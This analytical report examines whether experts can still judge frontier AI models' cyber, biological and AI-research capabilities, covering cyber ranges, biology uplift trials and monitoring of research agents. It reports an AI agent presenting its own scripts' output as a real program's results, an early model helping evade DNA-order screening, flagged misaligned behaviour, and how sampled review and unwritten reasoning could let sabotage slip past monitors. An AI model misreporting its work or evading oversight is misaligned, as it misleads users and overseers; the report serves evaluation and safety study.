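Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones. Irregular therefore predicted poorly what these models would find difficult, as the argument from uneven capabilities would suggest. This would have mattered more if Irregular had stopped testing Sol after its low score on the Easy challenges. The Elite challenges may be too hard for both models, but some may also have no solution.

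Tests with planted flaws avoid this uncertainty but can make models look more capable than they are. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, in which all nine models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. One genuine flaw is a small sample, and Astra has since found several in other products or in Irregular's tests, but the difference in scores explains why testers go to the trouble of using real targets.

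Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This conclusion is more cautious than OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Both may be right if Irregular defines hardening more strictly. In Irregular's browser challenge, one of the browser's main protections was turned off, so Astra's attack would not have been enough to take over a browser with ordinary settings.

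### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was a closer test of OpenAI's second condition, carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal. This cyber range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI told the models to gain control of the research part of the network and gave them no hints.

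AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. An infrastructure problem cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra.

| Range | Model | Published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
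| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so its true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

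The successes also make Sol's failures more informative. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal. If every model had failed, AISI could not have been sure that the network had one. Astra's success showed that the task Sol failed was possible.

AISI can no longer use the number of successful runs to tell the two Astra models apart, but it can still compare their speed and cost. On this network, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures do not show whether either model could break into a better-protected network.

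News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought their findings supported the Critical rating for both models. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. The experts had not planned a route for the models, but they could recognise this behaviour as new and confirm that it had worked.

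A mistake in the network's configuration weakens the test's support for the Critical rating, because it let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold. OpenAI's second condition refers to an attack from beginning to end, but these runs skipped part of the beginning. If getting that foothold is the hardest part for the models, the results overstate what they could do from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

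AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what someone could do with the public versions.

### What AISI did not foresee

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, and Diario TI gives a similar account. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, was less specific in public, saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

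CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 outpaced its forecasts even though AISI kept raising them. In May, AISI had already reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its latest estimate of the trend.

A wrong forecast does not refute the ordering claim, which requires experts to judge a system once it exists, not to predict when it will arrive. AISI could grade the runs just as reliably as if it had expected them. The NCSC's review also does not show that skilled human attackers would have failed, because the reviewers looked over the design rather than spending many hours attacking it.

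The forecast matters more for how useful the lead is. Zero Energy took five months to build, and about five months passed between AISI's first results for Mythos in April and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI went from a range that the best model could complete in 3 of 10 runs to one that the best models completed every time. It has no result on Zero Energy between complete failure and complete success, so AISI had no warning from the range that a model was getting close to completing it.

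The scores also don't establish the models' upper limit. Diario TI reports that AISI describes its findings as a floor, and Engadget quotes AISI's belief that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it published. Help Net Security notes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. This uncertainty matters more for deciding whether Astra's successor needs even stronger safeguards than for the threshold OpenAI has already declared crossed.

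Experts could still judge these models at the end of 2026. They could grade the attacks, and some challenges remained unsolved. Counting from OpenAI's designation on September 1, models had been past the cyber risk threshold for at least three months without exceeding expert judgment when AISI published its results.

### From a range to a defended organisation

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. Irregular's shorter exercises suggest this gap could be important. Astra succeeded every time in the exercises on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. If attacks on a well-monitored organisation fail mainly because they are detected, Astra may be only slightly more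 dangerous to such an organisation than Sol, even though it did far better on Zero Energy.

Other simplifications may have made the range harder to attack than a real network. AISI's network was small and had no cloud services, but it also had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the test network may be more secure than many real company networks. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

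AISI could make a range more realistic by adding defenders, but the result would then depend on their skill as well as the model's. Although a machine could still check whether each attack succeeded, experts would have to decide which defenders were typical enough for the score to be meaningful.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Earlier research shows how quickly an answer to that question can become outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by RAND, a US research organisation, in which people with AI assistance did not do significantly better at cyber challenges and almost never solved the harder ones. Given the same challenges, AI agents based on models from 2026 solved each in under an hour with little guidance. The models had improved and people no longer had to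 carry out the steps themselves, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. It does show that the RAND result was not lasting evidence that novices posed no threat.

Real attacks have so far been less impressive than the test results. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. These incidents do not yet show anyone using Critical-level capabilities to cause harm, though attackers who found a new way in would have good reason to hide it.

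Astra's safeguards may also protect people for only a limited time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, are 4–6 months behind the most capable models, according to the AISI research that Haigh cites. He expects open-weight models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Experts may still be able to judge those models accurately, but developers cannot withdraw them once they are released.

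## Biology: thresholds declared without a direct test

Nobody can test a model's biological danger as directly as AISI tested break-ins on Zero Energy, because that would mean letting someone try to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help. Experts have to infer the danger from safer tasks that resemble parts of that work. Without a direct test, OpenAI and Anthropic have both declared biological thresholds crossed.

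At the lower biological thresholds, a virologist can usually tell whether a model's advice to a beginner is sound, but has much more trouble telling whether the beginner could have used it.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti considers how an AI company might find out whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The company could start with knowledge questions. When Righetti wrote, models could already score among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, but sceptics could reply that the models were repeating facts anyone can look up. The UK's AISI therefore had experts write questions that a web search would not answer, and models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each question.

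A model that answers factual questions correctly may still not help when an experiment goes wrong, as new experiments often do. The company could next test the model on troubleshooting questions, in which experts describe a procedure and its disappointing result, and the model has to find the cause. FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to science, ran such a test and found that models did far worse than PhD researchers. Even if a later model passed, a layperson might not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

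Testers can investigate that problem by having novices work with harmless materials in a laboratory, half with an AI system and half with only the internet. Even if the AI clearly helped, sceptics could object that a dangerous pathogen may be harder to make than a harmless one, or that a criminal may not have a proper laboratory. An attack also involves much more than laboratory work.

Righetti concludes that such tests are informative in only one direction. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but a model that passes a hard one may or may not be dangerous. When models pass, developers build a harder test, and low scores on it are reassuring only until models pass it too. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives an example of how short this period can be. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's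 o1-preview scored 75% at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% for experts with internet access.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how models compared with experts on several of these substitutes in July 2025.

| Test | Expert scores | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions, multiple choice | Average 40% | All above the average |
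| Knowledge that normally comes from hands-on experience, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile of PhD experts; 80% by consensus | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Troubleshooting of published procedures, 108 questions, written answers | Median 42%; 54% by consensus | All below both |

The models outscored about four in five PhD experts when choosing from a list of answers, but did worse than the median expert when writing their own. The tests cover different material, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a beginner who needs help will not have a list of possible answers to give the model.

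Righetti expected that models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test that existed by then as early as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers would still think the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. The first prediction was close to correct. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests. The model's results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

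### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025. Its difficult questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44%.

In its December 2026 assessment, SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain its lead over the experts. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's capability. A member of the public using the released product, with its safeguards, would get less help than the scores suggest.

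Experts who score 22% on this test still succeed in the laboratory. They work on problems they understand, ask colleagues for advice, and repeat an experiment until it works, none of which the VCT measures. A model that scores nearly three times as high as a virologist on hard questions is therefore not three times as good at virology, and the score alone does not show how much of a virologist's practical ability the model could pass on to someone else.

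### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. They registered their methods in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

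Of the 77 novices who had AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The true completion rate with AI could plausibly be as high as 13% (the top of a 95% confidence interval), about twice the rate Hong and colleagues observed without AI. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

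Hong and colleagues also analysed the individual tasks, at which more people succeeded. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval included no benefit. If the benefit is real, it could compound over a long project. For example, multiplying the chance of success on each of four independent tasks by 1.4 would multiply the chance of completing all four by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

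The models in the trial were more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a persistent problem with laboratory trials because they take months to run and analyse. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could not have been completed in those three weeks.

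Righetti would like a still more demanding trial. Novices would get $50,000, perhaps three months and a laboratory of the kind someone might set up in a garage, and would have to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish without human help. Half would have an AI mentor. He thinks experts and decision-makers might agree that a model which passed this test was dangerous, but he admits that it is unclear what should count as passing, such as whether it would be alarming if 5% of the novices succeeded or whether it would have to be 50%.

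Hong and colleagues' results show why a success rate means little by itself. More than 5% of their novices completed the core sequence with the internet but without AI, so internet access alone would have met a 5% threshold for danger. One reader of Righetti's essay asks what would follow if novices did well both with and without AI. Another replies that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would do little about it.

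A third objection in the same discussion is that a lack of basic laboratory skill protects the public only slightly, because many people have some laboratory experience. A trial with novices cannot show how much AI would help people with that experience. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both cover people with some technical training, so a model could cross either and still be of little use to a complete beginner.

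### Why a high score may not help a beginner

In 2025 OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each trying potentially dangerous biological tasks with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse. OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as a specialist on biology questions. But it got some details wrong in ways that could set back a person with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgment.

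A specialist can often recognise a wrong answer and ask again, whereas a beginner may act on it. Suppose a project raises ten questions as hard as those in the VCT, and the model answers each correctly 61% of the time. It would answer all ten correctly only 0.7% of the time (0.61¹⁰), and a user who cannot tell good answers from bad would not catch the errors. Most questions in a real project are easier, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. But it shows how a model that outscores every expert could be very useful to someone who can check its answers and still leave a beginner stuck.

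Some errors are especially hard for a beginner to notice. When SecureBio's testers gave ChatGPT agent a task that required a specialist design program, the model could not run the program. It wrote its own scripts instead and presented their output as the program's results. A user who had never seen the program's real output would have had little reason to doubt these results.

This kind of failure should become rarer as models improve, and beginners may get better at using them. The gap between test scores and uplift that Hong and colleagues found in 2025 may therefore have narrowed. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, write that SecureBio is moving from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to cause harm.

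### What the developers declared

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that it expected its coming models to reach the High level. It said that waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient would not be acceptable. It planned laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks but began putting safeguards in place without waiting for the results.

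The following month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It conceded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But it reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together push a model over it. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant step.

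OpenAI's reasoning is sensible, but if no single improvement decides whether the threshold has been crossed, the date of the declaration is partly a matter of choice, and OpenAI could have defended making it one model earlier or later. OpenAI was more confident that ChatGPT agent had not reached Critical. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried to design new threats with the model's help. They found that the model summarised the published literature well but did not help significantly in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

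Anthropic has likewise concluded that its models reached CB-1, its lower threshold, but not CB-2. The conclusion about CB-2 needs stronger evidence because it rules out a capability. CB-2 also concerns well-funded teams of recent PhDs, who could catch many of the mistakes that would defeat a beginner, so novices' poor results in a laboratory are weak evidence that the models fall short of it.

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer described the High level in biology as merely a precaution. In the passages Zvi quotes from its safety document, the company says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. It also says it is starting to prepare for models that cross the Critical threshold and is developing four scenarios to analyse threats and safeguards in more detail. Two leading experts who tested the model found it weak overall at coming up with threats. Zvi doubts, without much confidence,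 that it deserves the Critical label.

Besides the gain on the VCT, SecureBio found a modest improvement on a test about human pathogens. The model did worse than its predecessor on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised knowledge. It was also asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Testers can score this last task by measuring how well the rebuilt tool works, but they have no comparable way to measure how much the ability would help someone build a weapon.

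SecureBio considered a finding about safeguards the most important part of its assessment. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether models refuse to help people evade that screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the separate filters switched off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout.

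In this respect biology resembles cyber offence. Experts may be unable to test directly whether a model is dangerous, but they can count how often it refuses a request. Researchers who spoke to Transformer expected developers to need evidence about countermeasures once models had dangerous capabilities. Refusal tests provide some of this evidence, but they cover only the requests and the ways around the safeguards that the testers thought of.

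### How closely experts agree

When developers have no decisive experiment, they rely on experts to estimate how dangerous a model's answers are. Experts can disagree even when the model is no better than they are. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently graded the same material. Some of it showed how well models resisted pressure to help with something harmful, and some showed how usable their answers were when they did help.

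The specialists agreed closely on resistance and usability, scoring 0.91 and 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on overall verdicts, with values of 0.71 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If there were three equally common verdicts, two specialists would have given the same one about four times in five.

One of the three graders was consistently stricter than the others, by roughly 7 to 12 points out of 100. That gap matters little when experts rank models, because a strict grader marks all of them down, but it can be decisive when a developer compares a score with a fixed cut-off. Righetti mentions an early OpenAI study that treated an expert score of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. The researchers conceded that the number was fairly arbitrary and that the result depended heavily on who did the judging. An answer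 that most graders scored at 8.5 could fall below the cut-off with a grader who was one point stricter.

These figures also measure only agreement about text. Three experts who agree that a set of instructions is usable may all be wrong about what a novice could do with it. Hong and colleagues compared expectations about novices with what novices did, but only for harmless tasks. For dangerous tasks, only an attack could show that the experts were wrong.

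### Whether "cannot rule out" is a judgment

When a developer announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, defenders of the ordering claim can point out that its experts noticed the danger in time. OpenAI's 2025 decision fits this description quite well. The models that Hong and colleagues tested date from about the same time as ChatGPT agent, and they gave novices little or no help in completing the core sequence. If that result is a fair guide, OpenAI adopted its safeguards before it strictly needed them. This will have inconvenienced some legitimate researchers, but it did not leave the public unprotected.

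The decision also required some expertise. OpenAI applied the High safeguards when a model's scores on several tests had approached or passed those of experts, not whenever it could not completely clear a model. Experts could therefore tell that a model was near the threshold, but not which side of it the model was on.

But the ordering claim requires experts to tell whether a system has the dangerous capability, and in July 2025 OpenAI's position was that it could not tell. On a strict reading, J had already arrived, and it may have arrived before T. The experts lacked an ethical experiment that could settle the question, and they would have lacked one no matter how far their skill exceeded the model's. Such a failure is usually explained by the model having surpassed the people testing it, but the same models still scored below the median expert on written troubleshooting.

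In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber offence, but further tests resolved the company's doubt in less than a month. In biology, by contrast, sixteen months passed between the precautionary declaration for ChatGPT agent and the firmer one for GPT-6.2 Astra. Test scores rose a great deal in that time, but the largest public trial of novices had found no clear benefit from the models of 2025. The firmer wording may well be right, since the newer models are much stronger, but it is still inferred from substitutes for a direct test.

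A precautionary declaration is therefore best understood as a reasonable decision made without knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It supports the view that developers can act in time at the lower biological levels, but provides little support for the claim that experts can judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. One cannot count every declaration as a successful detection, because a developer could make the same announcement whether or not the model was dangerous.

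Precaution will also be more disruptive at the next level. OpenAI can release a model it treats as High with safeguards that block dangerous requests. At the Critical level, its framework also requires safeguards during development, and in cyber these led the company to pause some of its own work. If experts again report that they cannot tell whether a model has crossed the biological threshold, OpenAI will have to decide whether their doubt justifies that disruption.

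## Automated AI research: a threshold measured mainly by the developers

A model that is good at AI research poses an indirect risk, because its developer could use it to build stronger models sooner, including models that are better at biology and cyber offence. Experts would then have less time to assess each dangerous system before they lost the ability to judge it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper from an expert workshop, warns that catastrophic capabilities could improve so quickly that governments fail to recognise new weapons and cyber threats in time to respond.

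This threshold is therefore relevant to the ordering claim in every domain. It is also the hardest threshold for outsiders to check, because most of the evidence comes from inside the companies doing the research.

### How faster research shortens a lead

Automating AI research need not change whether a system becomes dangerous before it surpasses expert judgment, but doubling the pace at which all its abilities improve halves the time remaining between the two. Suppose experts would have 8 months to assess dangerous biological models at the normal pace, and AI doubles the pace 2 months into that period. The remaining 6 months of progress then take 3 months, so experts have 5 months in total.

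Testers might speed up too, for instance by having AI systems help build cyber ranges. But faster model training will not help novices learn laboratory technique any faster, so a trial like Hong and colleagues' would still take months. Models may need new laboratory data to get better at biology, in which case faster AI research would bring the biological danger forward by less.

The acceleration could also compound, because each stronger model may help build the next one sooner. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 4 months. The table shows how long a lead of two or five doublings would last, depending on how long each doubling takes relative to the one before.

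| Each doubling takes | Lead of two doublings | Lead of five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 120% as long as the last | 8.8 months | 29.8 months |
| as long as the last | 8 months | 20 months |
| 80% as long | 7.2 months | 13.4 months |
| 50% as long | 6 months | 7.8 months |

Strong feedback shortens long leads the most, so experts would lose the most time in the domains where they had seemed to have plenty. In the bottom row, a 20-month lead shrinks by more than half, while an 8-month lead loses only 2 months. The top row is also possible, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI systems' ability to find them.

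### Judging the research and timing it

People can sometimes measure how fast a company is progressing even when they cannot judge the quality of its research. Suppose a model proposes a change to the training process that no researcher understands. The company can still train a model with the change and see whether it reaches the same accuracy with less computing power. It can then estimate its pace of progress by adding up such gains over six months.

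This somewhat supports the ordering claim where it is weakest, because Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level both include a condition about pace. But the company needs tests that its models have not saturated, or it will mistake the limit of the tests for a slowdown. It also needs to know why the pace changed.

Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles in a year in which it also triples its computing power. In a common model, pace is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 0.5, the extra computing power alone multiplies the pace by √3, or 1.73, and everything else, including AI researchers, multiplies it by only 1.15. If the exponent is 0.3, computing power contributes a factor of 1.39 and everything else 1.44. The company would therefore attribute a gain of either 15% or 44% to causes other than computing power, depending on the exponent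 it assumed.

A change of pace also takes time to detect. Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos was ahead of the cyber trend has a standard error of about 3 months, judging by its 90% interval. The difference between two models measured this precisely would have a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 months. A company moving at double pace gains one extra month of progress every month, so its extra progress would take more than 8 months to exceed two standard errors. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it would normally make in about 17 months.

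A developer can probably do better than this, because it can run the same tests on every intermediate version of a model. Outsiders have to work mostly from released models, so they would notice the acceleration later and might not be able to separate it from other causes.

### OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed AI self-improvement among the areas where OpenAI had "mature evaluations". The High level in this area is for a model whose effect would be like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI announced on November 17, 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level. According to Infobae, it was the first such model OpenAI had released to the public.

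Zvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests:

| Test | Task | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Explain why one of OpenAI's own experiments failed, using its code and logs | Whether the model finds the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip | Its speed, provided the output matches that of a reference program |
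| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch in less time | Time taken to reach a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power | The improved model's performance |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition | Accuracy on unseen examples, ranked against reference solutions |

A computer can calculate the score in the last four tests, which are examples of what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research. For the debugging test, an expert has to find the correct cause, but only once, when building the test. Researchers could therefore keep grading all five even if a model did the tasks far better than they could.

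None of these tests requires the model to choose a research question or decide whether a line of work is worth continuing for another year. This omission is reasonable for the High level, because an engineer working as an assistant would not usually make those decisions. It would be a serious gap in a test for a superhuman research scientist.

Zvi was struck by a very large jump in the NanoGPT score, which he takes as a sign of how quickly AI can go from helping little with a task to helping a great deal. He does not think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but he considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, a form of expert judgment that only its staff have.

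GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of High. Yet Zvi points out that the two models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. The index alone would have given little reason to expect the models to fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Particular skills matter more here than the overall level, as the argument from uneven capabilities would predict.

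OpenAI has no comparable set of tests for the next level. The AI self-improvement part of its GPT-6.2 system card, unlike the biology part, has only a section on tests for High, followed by assessments that OpenAI calls informational.

OpenAI could instead rely on the other criterion for Critical, which is met if a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Applying this criterion would require judgment as well as release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but someone would have to decide whether the improvement between them amounts to a generation and how much of that improvement was due to AI.

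### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its research its own models carry out. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, supervised by people, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, which it reported in September that it had not found.

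These findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 days of a 100-day project and now takes no time, while everything else takes as long as before. The project now takes 74 days, so the pace has risen by a factor of 100/74, or about 1.35. That is well short of a doubling, even on the generous assumption that Claude's share of the work takes no time.

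Claude could also help people with the work it does not lead. If it made them 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74 days of work, the whole project would take 49 days and the pace would double. Anthropic therefore cannot tell from the 26% figure alone whether it is near its threshold, and has to measure the pace.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, and they may have given Claude too much credit. If they had wrongly counted one task in ten as led by Claude, the February figure could not have been below 1%, so a constant bias of that kind cannot explain the rise. The rise could still come from a bias that grew over time, for instance if a newer model did the later ratings and applied a looser standard. Human raters could check this by rating a random sample of 200 tasks, which would be enough to estimate the share led by Claude to within about 6 percentage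 points.

The finding about pace has a different weakness, which is that a company catching up with a competitor can speed up for a while without any help from automated researchers. Zvi thinks there is at least some chance that a recent change in Anthropic's trend on the Epoch index came from catching up with OpenAI and from changes in Anthropic's resources and focus. An observer who ignored this might wrongly announce that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

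OpenAI's main published measure counts effort. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents therefore accounted for about three quarters of all workdays (3.1 of 4.1), but a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. OpenAI also said that, by its own metrics, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still have to define the tasks for such a system, and the company's agents still often need help to finish them.

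### What outsiders can measure

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures ability by time horizon. It gives a model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This measure is useful for automated research because a research project is largely a long sequence of such tasks. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least 16 hours", but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

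METR needs to observe a model failing to measure its time horizon, the task length at which its odds of success are even. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the longest tasks in a suite, which take people 16 hours. Its odds of success at that length are 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, the horizon is 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 32 hours. The tests cannot show which is right because the suite contains no tasks longer than 16 hours.

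This problem arose in practice when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR got three incompatible values and did not regard them as robust.

Saturation matters more here than it did for Zero Energy. Breaking into that network was close to the dangerous task itself, so a perfect score was strong evidence. But a research project can take months, and a model that succeeds at 16-hour tasks may or may not be able to complete one. METR's results therefore can't show whether a model could replace a research team.

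A separate measure of time horizon, from tests in which models answer without first reasoning in writing, is also close to its limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for GPT-6 Astra, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that this agrees with the UK AISI's 30-minute estimate, which used mathematics alone. The researchers behind the test suite had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

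These horizons are much shorter than METR's because the model cannot work through the problem in writing. They matter because developers monitor their research agents partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. If Astra needs no written reasoning to solve problems that take a person half an hour, some of the thinking behind a research decision may never appear in the record.

The most direct evidence about research quality comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

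Better-qualified judges would be hard to find, because the authors had already worked on the same questions. The papers were unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have learned the answers in training. The study supports the view that experts could still judge AI research in mid-2026 and that the agents were better at engineering than at the rest of the research.

However, with only two cases, experts who would accept 50% of such work in general would still reject both results a quarter of the time. Even an acceptance rate of 77% would produce two rejections about 5% of the time. The agents also used models older than GPT-6 Astra. As models improve, this method will become harder to interpret, because an author may reject a result for being wrong or for departing from their preferred approach. Authors can reduce this problem by giving reasons that others can check, such as an error in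 the analysis or a missing comparison.

### When models review the research

Experts can lose track of AI research because there is too much of it, even before it becomes too difficult for them. Suppose a researcher can review an agent's work in a tenth of the time the agent spent on it. If agents complete 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, reviewing everything would take 31% of the researcher's day, and if they complete ten, it would take the whole day.

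Developers have begun to give models part of this work. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra models with a system that alerts people who can stop the work. Before it extended GPT-6.2 Astra's internal use, it added a central system, Control Room, that can halt tasks on its own.

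Some automation is hard to avoid because of the number of tasks involved. One OpenAI simulation used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 9,000 hours, or about five working years, to read them all. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

J depends on what qualified people are able to judge, and they could still examine any task they chose, so delegating the reading does not mean that J has arrived. But that ability gives little protection if nobody uses it. Experts have to keep checking a sample of the work and comparing their verdicts with the models' ratings, or they will not know when those ratings go wrong.

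Sampling works well for estimating an average, such as the share of research that Claude leads, but badly for finding rare sabotage. If one contribution in 1,000 is corrupt and experts examine 500 at random, there is a 61% chance that their sample contains no corrupt contributions (0.999⁵⁰⁰). They might also fail to recognise a corrupt contribution when they examine it.

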